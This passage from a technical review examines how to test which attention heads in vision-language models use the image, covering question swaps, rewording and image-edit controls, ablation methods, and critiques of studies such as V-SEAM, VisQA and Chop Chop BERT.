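The tracking head scores (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.55. The indifferent head scores (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.20, which is its total attention to the image, 0.60, divided by the number of panels. The same formula applies to any head whose attention doesn't depend on the question. With six panels, such a head can't score above 1/6, or about 0.17, even if all its attention is on the image. An attention sink in one panel doesn't change this, because it adds to the same column in every row and so raises only one diagonal cell.

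Gandikota and Bau used raw attention because they wanted heads that attend to the image and put that attention on the correct panel. They considered normalising the weights by dividing each row by its total, so that only the distribution among the panels counted. The tracking head would then score 0.80 and the indifferent one 0.33. But a head that gave 99% of its weight to text and the remaining 1% always to the correct panel would get a perfect normalised score of 1.00, although it takes almost nothing from the image and its raw score is 0.01.

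However, a middling raw score is ambiguous. On six panels, a head whose attention doesn't depend on the question scores 0.10 if it puts 60% of its weight on the image. So does a head that puts only 10% of its weight on the image, but always on the right panel. Subtracting the mean of the off-diagonal cells would separate them, giving 0 for the first and 0.10 for the second. The best heads in Qwen3-VL-8B score above 0.5, so their attention must depend on the question, but the ambiguity could matter for lower-scoring heads.

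Most of the model's 1,152 heads score 0.05 or less. Gandikota and Bau called the 100 highest-scoring heads "gaze heads", and most of these are in layers 20–28. To check that the heads don't just respond to the wording of the six questions, they asked the model to describe the whole strip and recorded attention as it wrote. The gaze heads' attention stayed on the first panel while the model described it, then moved to each of the next five within a few tokens of when the description did. When they asked for the panels in reverse order, attention moved from right to left, so these heads don't just scan the strip from left to right. A hundred random heads showed neither pattern.

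Comparing questions finds different heads from those that stand out in a single attention map. Gandikota and Bau also ranked the heads by two earlier methods. The first measures how much attention a head gives to the image compared with other heads in its layer, and the second mainly measures how concentrated that attention is. None of the top ten gaze heads was in the top ten by the first method, and only one was in the top ten by the second. The top 100 gaze heads shared 43 heads with the top 100 by the first method and 26 with the top 100 by the second, compared with about nine expected by chance.

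Other evidence suggests that heavy image attention means little by itself. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) blocked image attention in the 100 heads with the most of it. On the study's measure of how much the answers depended on that attention, these heads scored −0.002, about the same as other heads from the same layers. A set of heads chosen by a targeted search scored 0.125.

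### Rewording as a control

A new question may change the model's answer just because it is worded differently. In an example from *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

To see how often harmless rewording changes a model's answer, Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model write ten rewordings of each question in NaturalBench, a set of simple but tricky questions about photos. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to every version for 67% of the questions. It was right on 85% of these, compared with 78.7% overall. The remaining 33% is an upper estimate of how often a single harmless rewording changes the answer, because one rewording changes fewer answers than ten do and the language model may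 sometimes have altered the meaning.

The rate varies with the model and the type of question. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) asked for an object's colour in eight ways, such as "What color is this car?" and "Identify the color of the car." Three models gave consistent results across all eight wordings for an average of 82% of the samples.

How often rewording a question changes the answer also depends on the kind of rewording. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) collected about 93,000 paraphrases of yes/no questions about chest X-rays. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", reversed the answer in 6–8% of cases. Changes in phrasing, such as from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", reversed it in 25–35%. This is another reason to be careful with the mirror questions, which differ in form as well as content.

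So a researcher who swaps "knife" for "apple" should also ask about each object in several ways. A difference in attention or answers between the two objects is meaningful only if it is clearly larger than the difference between two wordings of the same question.

Stable answers don't prove that a model uses the picture, since ignoring it removes a source of variation. Of the three models that Sadanandan and Behzadan compared most closely, MedGemma-27B changed its answers least under paraphrase, in 9.4% of cases. But it also gave the same answer 85% of the time when they replaced the X-ray with a plain grey image. The smaller MedGemma-4B changed its answers under paraphrase in 18.2% of cases, and gave the same answer without the X-ray only 66% of the time.

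*PARC* (2025) found that vision-language models handle rewording that keeps the meaning better than rewording that changes it, and that replacing a word with its opposite brought their consistency close to that of random guessing. This is a problem for question swaps, which depend on the model responding to the one word that is different.

### Other things that change with the question

Asking a different question about the same image can also change the difficulty. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* used 540 images, each with its original question and four new ones written by another model. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69% on the original questions to 42% on the hardest set, which the other model wrote after seeing only the image. The paper argues that because the images were the same, the differences in accuracy must show how far each wording lets a model answer from the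 text alone.

The 27-point fall doesn't show that the models had been guessing from the text, because the new questions were also harder. An AI rater put their average difficulty at 4.07 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for the originals, and human reviewers had to correct 43% of the reference answers in the hardest set. Models could answer very few of the original questions without the image, so guessing from the text can't account for most of the fall.

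Attention can also depend on the type of task, regardless of which object the question names. *CAI* (2025) gave a model 1,000 photos, each with a request for a caption and two other questions. Certain heads attended much more to the image when the model was asked for a caption. Comparing "Describe the photo" with "Is there a knife?" would therefore pick out these heads even if they play no role in locating a knife.

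If a head's attention still moves from the knife to the apple whenever the question does, even with all of this controlled for, that shows only a correlation between the question and the attention. Gandikota and Bau make the same point about their own scores. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) gives an example in which the answer did not match the attention. Given an altered Audi logo with five rings instead of four, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five in its last layer but answered "4".

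Even when attention and answers change together, the change in attention may explain little of the change in answers. Fan and colleagues increased the model's attention to the relevant box in yes/no and multiple-choice questions to match its attention in the open-ended versions. This raised accuracy on GQA by about 1.3 percentage points. They call the shift in attention the principal cause of the inconsistency, but the gain is small next to an inconsistency rate above 15%, although the two figures measure different things.

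A changed answer also doesn't identify the head responsible, since one new word can affect hundreds of heads. Asked "Is the banana yellow?" and then "Is the banana blue?", a model may correctly answer "yes" and "no" from the language prior alone. A head that matches colour words to objects, like the one in the train example, would change its attention between the two questions even if the model didn't use its output.

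## Changing the picture and keeping the question

An image swap keeps the question the same and changes the photo. For example, a researcher might ask "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?" about one photo with the knife near the bottom and another with the knife near the top. A model that always outputs its highest-scoring answer will give the same answer both times if it uses only the question, so any change in its answer must come from the photo.

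Unchanged attention is weak evidence that a head's output stayed the same after an image swap, unlike after a question swap, because the value vectors change with the photo. A head could give the same weight to the same patch in both runs but pass on "red" in one and "blue" in the other.

### What each kind of change holds constant

| Change to the picture | What stays the same | What else may change |
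|---|---|---|
| Blank or unrelated image | Only the question | The whole scene |
| Noise or blur everywhere | Rough layout and colours | All fine detail, relevant or not |
| Grey or blurred patch over one region | The rest of the image | The question may no longer have an answer |
| Similar photo with a different answer | The general type of scene | Background, lighting, other objects |
| Removal of one object | The rest, if the removal works | Traces where the object was |
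| Edit to one object, attribute or relation | The rest, if the edit works | Traces of editing; the scene may become improbable |

A blank image shows only whether the model needs a picture at all. An unrelated photo can also be used to check a method. *AnswerMap* (2026) describes a way to map what matters in an image by cutting it into strips and asking the model whether each strip contains the object in question. The maps agreed well with the point the model gave when asked to locate the object. When the strips came from an unrelated photo, agreement fell to chance, so the maps depended on the picture.

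Blurring an image removes detail gradually. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred the images of twelve benchmarks at seven increasing strengths. At the strongest, nobody could make out the outlines of objects. Even so, 32% of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B stayed the same at every level, as did 29% from the 7B version and 48% from a LLaVA model.

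Unchanged answers were also usually right. On RePOPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur. Zhou and colleagues conclude that benchmarks give credit for answers that don't depend on visual detail.

The RePOPE result could also occur if a model uses the sharp photo properly but answers "no" whenever it can't make anything out. If about half of the correct answers are "no", its accuracy would fall to about 50% under strong blur. About half of its answers would never change, and nearly all of those would be right. This is close to what happened, so the unchanged answers don't show that the model ignored the sharp photos. Some answers may also be justified after blurring, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because colours and layout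 can be enough to answer a question about the weather.

Covering one region tests more specifically whether the answer depends on that region. *AnswerMap* reports an experiment in which Qwen3-VL-4B answered questions correctly, then answered them again with an eighth of the image covered in grey. On questions that require reading text in photos, covering the cells that the map ranked highest changed 53% of the answers, compared with 8% for random cells. Covering the cells with the most attention in one layer changed 19%. Blurring the cells gave almost the same results on these text questions, so the grey squares themselves probably didn't cause the changes. On GQA, covering the most attended cells changed 3.0% of answers, fewer than the 4.5% for random cells. Attention from a whole layer may hide individual heads that attend to the right place, but these results are more evidence against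 relying on a single heatmap.

When the knife is covered, the question about its position has no right answer, so researchers can predict only that the model will do worse. A photo with the knife somewhere else is more informative because they can predict which answer the model should give.

The second VQA dataset, from 2017, was an early example of changing the picture and keeping the question. Annotators built its balanced pairs by matching each photo with a similar one that gave the same question a different answer. For example, the answer to "Who is wearing glasses?" might be "man" for one photo and "woman" for the other. The photos are real and have no editing traces, but the two in a pair also differ in many other ways. If the model's answer changes between them, the model has used something in the photo, but it may not be the glasses.

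In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2020) kept more of the scene constant by using a neural network to remove objects and fill in the background. Removing an object irrelevant to the question should leave the answer unchanged, but removing one of three zebras should change the answer to "How many zebras are there?" from 3 to 2. The models they tested made errors in both cases. The irrelevant removals are especially useful because they show how often a model changes its answer just because the photo was edited.

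### V-SEAM: editing objects, attributes and relations

*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) combined edits like these with tests of individual heads. It used two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, and 12,647 yes/no questions from GQA, about half with the answer "yes". The questions cover three levels: attributes (colour and material), objects (animals, vehicles and indoor items) and relations (spatial positions and actions).

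To make an edit, Wang, Hu and Jiang first had GPT-4o change one element of the question, such as changing "Is the chair made of wood?" to "Is the chair made of metal?" A segmentation program then outlined the chair, and an image editor repainted only that region to match the new question. An object-level edit might replace a chair with a table, and a relation-level edit might move a cat from the left of a sofa to the right. They checked the results by hand and discarded under 1% of the rewritten questions and about 10% of the edited images, because the edit had either failed or changed something outside the region.

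The models then answered the original question about both pictures. Wang, Hu and Jiang kept only the cases in which a model answered correctly for the original picture and differently for the edited one. They call the second answer a failure because it differs from the first, but "no" is the right answer once the chair is metal. Because they selected cases this way, V-SEAM can't show how often models change their answer after an edit.

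They chose edits over noise partly because strong noise can make an image unlike anything in the training data, which can distort the results of copying activity between runs. To measure how much their edits disturbed the picture, they compared the image encoder's overall features before and after. For colour questions, the similarity was 0.92 for edits, 0.60 for masking a region and 0.34 for the strongest noise, where 1 means identical. High similarity shows that an edit is small, but an edit that changed nothing would score 1, so the score can't replace checking the edits by hand.

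Wang, Hu and Jiang used the picture pairs to help locate the layers involved. They copied internal values from the run on the original picture into the run on the edited one and measured how much the logit for the original answer recovered. LLaVA and InstructBLIP both connected objects with the words of the question in about layers 5–10, and attributes and relations in about layers 9–15. At the last token, the most influential attention step was in layer 16 for LLaVA and layer 13 for InstructBLIP.

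### Helpful and harmful heads in V-SEAM

To score a head, Wang, Hu and Jiang replaced its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. With $y$ for the correct answer, they measured

$$\Delta p_h = p(y \mid \text{head } h \text{ replaced}) - p(y \mid \text{head } h \text{ intact}).$$

They called a head positive if replacing it lowered this probability on questions the model had answered correctly, and negative if replacing it raised the probability on questions the model had got wrong. They listed the ten strongest positive and ten strongest negative heads for each of the seven question types.

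The formula uses only the original photos, so Wang, Hu and Jiang could have produced the same lists without editing any pictures. The lists don't identify the heads that carried the difference between a wooden chair and a metal one.

The negative heads were the most widely shared. In LLaVA, head 11 in each of the last three layers was among the ten most harmful for all seven question types. InstructBLIP had one such head, in layer 30. Positive heads overlapped less. In LLaVA, the lists for colour and material shared three heads, the lists for the three kinds of object also shared three, and the two relation lists shared two. In InstructBLIP, the same groups shared two, four and seven. Two random lists of ten from about a thousand heads would rarely share any, so chance does not explain this overlap, but most of LLaVA's positive heads were not shared by every question type in a level.

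Wang, Hu and Jiang also measured attention to the relevant object for two question types, animals and actions. Positive heads placed 79–87% of their attention inside the object's box, and negative heads 7–16%. This suggests that negative heads distract the model with background. Another effect may also be involved, because four of InstructBLIP's heads are in both the positive and the negative top ten for colour. A head that strengthens whichever answer the model already favours would appear in both lists, since it would help when the model is right and do harm when it is wrong.

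They then rescaled the heads' outputs. They multiplied the output of each positive head by a factor between 1 and 2 and that of each negative head by a factor between 0 and 1, with the largest changes for the heads with the strongest effects. The table shows accuracy (%), averaged over the question types at each level:

| Change to the heads | LLaVA: attributes | objects | relations | InstructBLIP: attributes | objects | relations |
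|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 90.2 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 91.1 | 89.3 |
| Ten random heads removed | 77.5 | 89.9 | 82.9 | 79.3 | 91.1 | 89.2 |
| Ten positive heads removed | 75.0 | 88.1 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 76.5 |
| Ten negative heads removed | 81.8 | 92.8 | 89.1 | 82.8 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| All twenty rescaled | 82.8 | 93.2 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 94.7 | 96.4 |

Most of the gain came from suppressing negative heads. Removing random heads changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so the chosen heads matter more than typical ones.

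The full gains of 3–8 points probably overestimate the gains on new questions, because Wang, Hu and Jiang tested on the same questions they had used to choose the heads. When they chose heads using only a tenth of the questions, LLaVA's average accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.3%, compared with 89.1% when they used all of them. The heads and scores from GQA also improved the two models on two other datasets, but only by 0.8 to 3 points.

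### Pictures that contradict expectation

V-SEAM's edits often produce ordinary scenes, such as a room with a metal chair. Other researchers deliberately create improbable ones, such as a peacock with three legs. A model that relies on what peacocks usually look like will answer "2", so researchers can distinguish this error from a random mistake.

Older models nearly always gave the usual count when a familiar thing had been altered. In 2025, *Vision Language Models are Biased* reported an average accuracy of 17% on counting questions about such altered pictures. Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, many of them animal pictures from that paper's benchmark, and asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B the same question about both pictures in each pair. It answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures, and for 131 of these it gave the same number after the edit. *Beyond Perception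 Errors* (2026) reports that two Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0% on the altered animals but nearly 100% on a companion set of animal-counting questions designed to avoid the bias.

Newer models do better, although counting legs is still hard for them. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of question on ordinary and edited pictures. Gemma-4 31B answered 88% of the ordinary ones correctly and 67% of the edited ones, and Qwen3-VL 32B answered 87% and 61%. When asked how many legs the edited animals had, Gemma scored 21.3% and Qwen 4.2%. These scores rose to 70.1% and 35.8% when the prompt included 16 other pictures with correct answers, so much of the failure was not due to an inability to see the legs.

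*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports large drops in closed models too. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on original pictures to 46.7% on edited ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Six open models fell from 61–84% to 28–40%. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in nearly all of its errors on edited pictures. However, the prompts drew attention to the usual fact before asking the question, so these figures probably overstate how often the models would make such errors in ordinary use.

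Famous photographs produce a similar effect. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced the face of a public figure with a synthetic one and asked who was in the picture. Kimi-K3 still named the original person in 62.1% of its responses. That is sometimes reasonable, because the clothes, the setting and the other people still point to the original person. But in the cases where Kimi-K3 correctly rejected the new face shown alone, it still judged the full photo authentic 63.6% of the time.

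In a wider set of forgeries, Bao and colleagues asked models whether a photo was authentic and why. GPT-5.6 both detected the forgery and identified what had changed in 19.8% of cases, and Gemini-3.8-Flash in 46.6%. When the researchers also asked the models to check the people, objects and era against what they knew, the figures rose to 36.0% and 55.1%.

The unedited part of the picture can also affect the answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. If a model gives the same answer after an edit, that answer may therefore come from the rest of the photo as well as from the question.

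### What can go wrong with an edit

Editing programs often fail on the scenes that would be most useful. Wang, Wu and colleagues had two annotators answer the question for each edited picture without knowing the intended answer. They kept a picture only if both annotators gave the intended answer and found no serious flaws, which left 510 of 936. About 90% of colour and shape edits passed, but only 36% of leg-count edits and 38% of edits to spatial relations. The image generator may have learned the same biases as the models under test, so it tends to draw the usual number of legs.

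Even a convincing edit may leave traces that affect the model. Wang, Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by having the same image generator redraw or create the ordinary pictures, so that both sets would have similar traces. Bao and colleagues used the same editor to make control edits that contradict no known fact, such as replacing an unnamed bystander. Two programs for detecting fake images did little better than chance on their collection, so obvious traces are less likely, but a vision-language model might still respond to something the detectors miss.

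The ordinary and edited sets may also have different correct answers. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' questions about which way an object faces, the answer is always "front", "back", "left" or "right" for ordinary pictures and "up" or "down" for edited ones. Qwen3-VL 32B scored 93.3% on the ordinary pictures and 45.9% on the edited ones. They point out that part of this gap may come from trouble with unusual directions, whatever the object.

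Even a good image edit can't identify the head responsible for a changed answer, and neither can a new question. Changing the color of one chair can alter image tokens all over the picture, which can change the outputs of hundreds of heads. To find out which of these heads affect the answer, researchers have to change the heads themselves.

*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, a 2026 paper on training with edited images, gives written rules for edits that cover some of these problems. Combined with the controls above, they suggest a short checklist for a pair of pictures:

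- The edit changes one object, attribute or relation, and the change is large enough to see.
- The old answer is clearly wrong for the new picture, and exactly one new answer is right.
- People who don't know the intended answers agree on the right answer for each picture.
- Both pictures have been through the same editor or generator.
- A control picture has an edit of similar size to something irrelevant, and its right answer is the same as before.
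- Across the whole set, each answer is right equally often for original and edited pictures.

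## Removing a head

Testing whether a head is necessary requires disabling it. A transformer has no built-in way to do this, so researchers have to replace the head's output with something else, and the result can depend heavily on the replacement they choose.

### What takes the place of the output

Papers call removing a head ablation, pruning, masking or chopping, and readers can rarely tell the method from the name. The table lists the main methods, starting from the usual head output, $h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Here $x$ is the input (the photo and question), $x'$ is another input, and $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to.

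| Method | What replaces $h_i(x)$ | What the head still passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | Nothing |
| Uniform attention | $W_O \frac{1}{n}\sum_j v_j$ | The average content of all the tokens |
| Mean ablation | The average of $h_i(x')$ over many inputs | Whatever its outputs have in common |
| Resample ablation | $h_i(x')$ for one random input | An ordinary output, but for the wrong photo and question |
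| Counterfactual ablation | $h_i(x')$ for one matched input | Everything the two inputs share |
| Attention knockout | $W_O \sum_{j \notin S} A'_{ij} v_j$ | Content from tokens outside the blocked set $S$ |

Zero ablation is the simplest. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's output by a mask variable $\xi_h$ before adding up the heads in a layer:

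$$a_i = \sum_h \xi_h\, h_i^{(h)}$$

Setting one $\xi_h$ to 0 removes that head.

In VisQA, Jaunet and colleagues use "pruning" to mean making a head's attention uniform. In the example with the knife, the apple and the plate, the weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 would all become 0.33. The head would still pass on the average of the three values, including a third of the knife's. This tests whether it matters where the head attends, which is narrower than testing whether the head matters. Pruning wouldn't change a head that already spreads its attention evenly, even if its output is important.

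Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. For example, the replacement can still carry the information that the question is about a knife if all the reference questions are about knives, but not if they cover every kind of object. Two researchers who apply mean ablation to the same head can therefore test different things if they use different reference inputs.

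Attention knockout works on the scores before the softmax. The researcher adds a mask $M$ to them,

$$A' = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right),$$

with $M_{ij} = -\infty$ wherever token $i$ should not attend to token $j$, and 0 elsewhere. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, the blocked tokens get no weight, and the other weights grow until the row adds up to one again. Blocking the knife would give the apple 0.73 and the plate 0.27. The head passes on nothing from the knife, but it passes on about three times as much of the apple as before.

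All of these methods also disturb the heads in later layers, which compute their queries, keys and values from the altered running vectors. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) describes pattern-preserving ablation, which limits this disturbance. The method records every attention weight in a run of the intact model, then reuses those weights in a second run without the head. The later heads attend to the same tokens as before, so only the values they pass on can change. In the paper's text-only models, this gave similar results to ordinary zeroing.

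Keeping the recorded weights can also hide what a head does. Suppose one head passes on the word "knife" and a later head uses this to find the knife in the photo. With the recorded weights, the later head would still attend to the knife after the first head was removed, so the first head would look unnecessary.

### Why damage need not reveal a function

Removing a head may disrupt the model even if the head carries no information about the photo. Suppose one number in a head's output is 10 for a red car, 11 for a green one and 12 for a blue one. During training, the later layers only received values in this range. Zero is far outside that range, so setting the output to zero could disrupt every later computation that depends on this number, including those unrelated to colour.

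A second head might output 11 for every photo. Its output contains no information about the car, but the later layers have adjusted to that constant, so zeroing it could reduce accuracy as much as zeroing the first head. Someone who saw accuracy fall in both cases might conclude that both heads detect colour.

Replacing each head's output with its mean, 11, would leave the second head unchanged. But for the first head, 11 is the value for a green car, so mean ablation would give the model false information about every car that isn't green. Resample ablation might give the model the value for a blue car when the car is red.

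Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input, and only this effect shows what the head contributed. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

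$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_h(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_h(x,a)$ is its prediction when the constant $a$ replaces the head's output, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two predictions. The best constant can't do more damage on average than zero or the mean, which are also constants. It also can't do more damage on average than random outputs from other inputs, since these amount to a mixture of constants. No constant carries information about the particular input, so any extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing.

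Li and Janson found that the extra damage was large in GPT-2 small, an early language model, when the model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. They ablated each attention head and feed-forward block separately. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did only 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using the mean and 18% as much as using a random other output. Zeroing also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation with other names in the sentence. Its rank correlation with that method was 0.59, compared with 0.91 for the best constant.

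This was one small text model on a narrow task, and the proportions may differ for photos. Replacing a head's output with the constant that does least damage can also make the head look less important than it is. If most right answers in a test set are "no", that constant may favour "no", and the head's role in the remaining questions would hardly show.

Zero ablation remains common because it needs no reference inputs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to reduce a model to the parts needed for one task, but zeroing was so disruptive that the model needed many more components to perform well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation, which is sensible because an effect that appears with only one kind of replacement may come from the replacement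 itself.

### Disabling heads in VisQA

The first experiments on VQA models date from 2021 and mostly used zeros or uniform attention. Jaunet and colleagues asked six outside specialists to try VisQA. The model was a version of the small LXMERT trained first on correct object labels and then on a real detector's output. It answered 57.8% of GQA questions correctly.

When asked "Is the person wearing shorts?", the model correctly answered "yes". In the first layer where objects attend to words, one head strongly linked the box around the shorts to the word "shorts", and boxes such as "woman" and "leg" to the word "person". A specialist suggested that without good links at this stage, the model could hardly recover and might rely on biases in the data.

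To test this, Jaunet and colleagues disabled all four heads in that step. The answer changed to "no", the most frequent answer to such questions. Attention in the following layers also became weaker, and in some heads it became almost uniform.

This result fits the specialist's suggestion, but it also fits other explanations. The test covered only one question and included no comparison with removing four heads from another layer. The later heads' weaker attention suggests that the damage spread, so "no" may be what this model tends to answer when anything important breaks. Pattern-preserving ablation would show whether the answer still changed when the later heads attended as before.

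In the second experiment, on the question about knives and pizzas, the word "and" received little or no attention, but 19 heads attended sharply to "both". Disabling those heads corrected the model's answer from "yes" to "no". Jaunet and colleagues then disabled them for all 34 questions with "and" in their evaluation set, which raised accuracy from 62% to 76%. With the two nouns swapped, disabling the heads raised accuracy from 64% to 74%.

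There were only 34 questions, so these percentages correspond to about 21 and 26 correct answers in the original order, a gain of five, and about 22 and 25 with the nouns swapped, a gain of three. If no answer got worse and each change was equally likely to help or harm, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time. The evidence is even weaker if some answers did get worse.

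Disabling heads changed the answer from "yes" to "no" in both examples, making it wrong for the shorts and right for the pizza. A general shift towards "no" would explain these changes even if the word "both" played no special role. It would also raise accuracy on the 34 questions if the model had been answering "yes" too often. Counting how many answers changed in each direction would help to distinguish a general shift from an effect specific to "both".

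In the third case, a woman is holding a hair dryer that the detector missed. When asked what she was holding, the model answered "remote-control", which isn't among the ten most common answers to this question. Some heads had linked the words "holding" and "woman" to boxes labelled "television" and "knob". With those heads disabled, the model gave a more common answer, "cell phone", so the heads seem to have been necessary for the "remote-control" mistake.

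### Disabling heads by type

Many of the same researchers ran a larger test in 2021. In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues used a small LXMERT that they call an oracle, because it receives the correct objects from human annotations instead of a detector's output. This removes one source of error, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from the transformer.

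They gave uniform attention to all heads of one type at a time and measured accuracy on GQA. The number of heads of each type follows from the model's design:

| Heads with uniform attention | Number of heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91.5% |
| Objects attending to objects | 40 | 91.4% |
| Objects attending to words | 20 | 68.1% |
| Words attending to objects | 20 | 52.8% |
| Words attending to words | 56 | 37.9% |

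Kervadec and colleagues concluded that most of the reasoning happens in the word tokens, which collect information from the objects. One likely reason is that the model predicts its answer from the classification token, which is in the same stream as the words.

A fall of 23 points doesn't fit their description of the model as resilient to the loss of attention from objects to words. The four heads in the shorts example also attend from objects to words, and disabling them changed the answer. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison is loose, but both results suggest that these heads matter.

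The 0.1-point fall for objects attending to objects is also less informative than it seems, because most of these heads already had nearly uniform attention in the intact model and the intervention changed little. The result shows that these heads don't need to weight some objects more than others. Zeroing them would test whether the model needs the average they pass on.

General damage may explain part of the largest fall. Tan and Bansal found that a model with no access to the images can get about 41% on GQA, although they used a different part of the dataset. With uniform attention between words, the oracle scored less than that, even though it still received every object. Averaging all the words together probably left it unable to use the question properly. This intervention also affected nearly three times as many heads as either of the two interventions on attention between words and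 objects.

Uniform attention is more natural for some heads than for others. Some of the oracle's heads attend sharply for certain questions and evenly for others, a pattern that Kervadec and colleagues call bimorph. In one layer, three of the four heads became sharp for questions that involve choosing a colour, while the fourth became uniform. Because uniform attention is ordinary for heads like these, a wrong answer after the intervention is better evidence that the sharp attention contributed to the model's original answer.

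Kervadec and colleagues also disabled random heads between words and objects, varying the number from none to all. In the oracle, accuracy on "choose" questions fell only after many heads were disabled, while accuracy on "verify" and "and" questions fell early and steeply. In an ordinary model with a detector, they found no such relation between the kind of question and the effect of disabling heads. They take this as evidence that the oracle's heads specialise, although any damage to the model would also reduce accuracy earlier on questions it was less certain about to begin with.

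### VisualBERT, one head at a time

In *Chop Chop BERT*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested every head in VisualBERT, which puts objects and words in a single sequence and has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. They zeroed one head at a time and measured accuracy on 12 types of question, from whether an object is present to what an object can be used for.

Their main table gives the effect of only the most influential head in each layer, for each question type. In 105 of the 144 combinations of layer and question type, even that head changed accuracy by less than 1%. Some of the changes were improvements. They then skipped one whole layer at a time, which usually had a much larger effect:

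| Question type | Accuracy of the intact model | Largest fall from one head | Largest fall from one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 95.2% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| Colour | 72.7% | 3.1% | 14.5% |
| Counting | 55.5% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| Activity recognition | 46.5% | 5.5% | 20.4% |
| Position | 27.0% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Utilities | 30.4% | 11.5% | 40.4% |

The drops in accuracy are relative to the intact model's accuracy, so a 10% drop from an accuracy of 50% would leave 45%. This makes the effects look larger for question types that the model was bad at. Skipping a layer lowered accuracy by up to 40.4% on utilities and 10.0% on object presence, but these were drops of about 12 and 9.5 percentage points.

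The largest effect of a single head, 11.54% on utilities, is also based on very few questions. All the changes for this type in the table are multiples of 1.92%, apart from rounding, and 1.92% is 1/52. So the intact model apparently answered 52 of these questions correctly, and its accuracy of 30.41% implies 171 questions in total. A fall of 11.54% is six questions, from 52 correct answers to 46. As this is also the largest change among the 12 heads in its layer, some of it may well be chance. By the same calculation, skipping the most important layer reduced the number of correct answers by 21, which is harder to attribute to chance.

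Comparing heads with layers isn't quite fair, because skipping a layer also removes its feed-forward network. Skipping layer 4 reduced accuracy on counting by 29.0%. When Gao and colleagues kept the layer but removed every head except the best one, accuracy fell by only 4.2%. Either one head can perform most of the function of all twelve, or losing the feed-forward network caused much of the larger drop.

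Skipping any of the last seven layers changed accuracy on object presence by less than 0.1%, while skipping layer 9 reduced accuracy on activity recognition by 16.5%. Gao and colleagues conclude that questions that need more reasoning depend on higher layers. Dividing by the intact model's accuracy doesn't affect this pattern, because it comes from comparing layers on the same type of question.

### Blocking attention to the image

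In models that read hundreds of image patches, attention knockout has the advantage that researchers can remove one route for information and leave the others open. Zhang and colleagues used it to find that image information in LLaVA-1.5-13b mostly passes through the question tokens on its way to the last token. They blocked attention in all heads at once, in windows of nine neighbouring layers, and moved the window through the model's 40 layers. For each position, they measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer,

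$$\frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100\%,$$

where $p_1$ is the probability in the intact model and $p_2$ the probability after blocking.

Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image reduced this probability most in the lowest layers, where it fell by around 60%, and around layer 10, where it fell by another 21% or so on average for four of the six question types. The second fall was smaller for the other two types, which compare objects or check whether either of two things is present.

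Zhang and colleagues then blocked only some of the patches. Blocking those outside the boxes around the objects in the question caused most of the first fall, and blocking those inside the boxes caused most of the second. They conclude that the model first adds general information about the whole image to the question tokens, then adds details of the relevant objects.

The evidence for the second step is better. Patches outside the boxes usually outnumber those inside, so blocking the outside patches removes more of the image and changes more of the attention weights. This might explain why the outside patches mattered more in the lowest layers, but it can't explain why the smaller group inside the boxes mattered more in later layers.

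In the middle layers, blocking the last token from attending to the question also reduced the probability of the answer, by up to about 30% for questions that offer a choice between two attributes. Blocking the last token from attending to itself made almost no difference.

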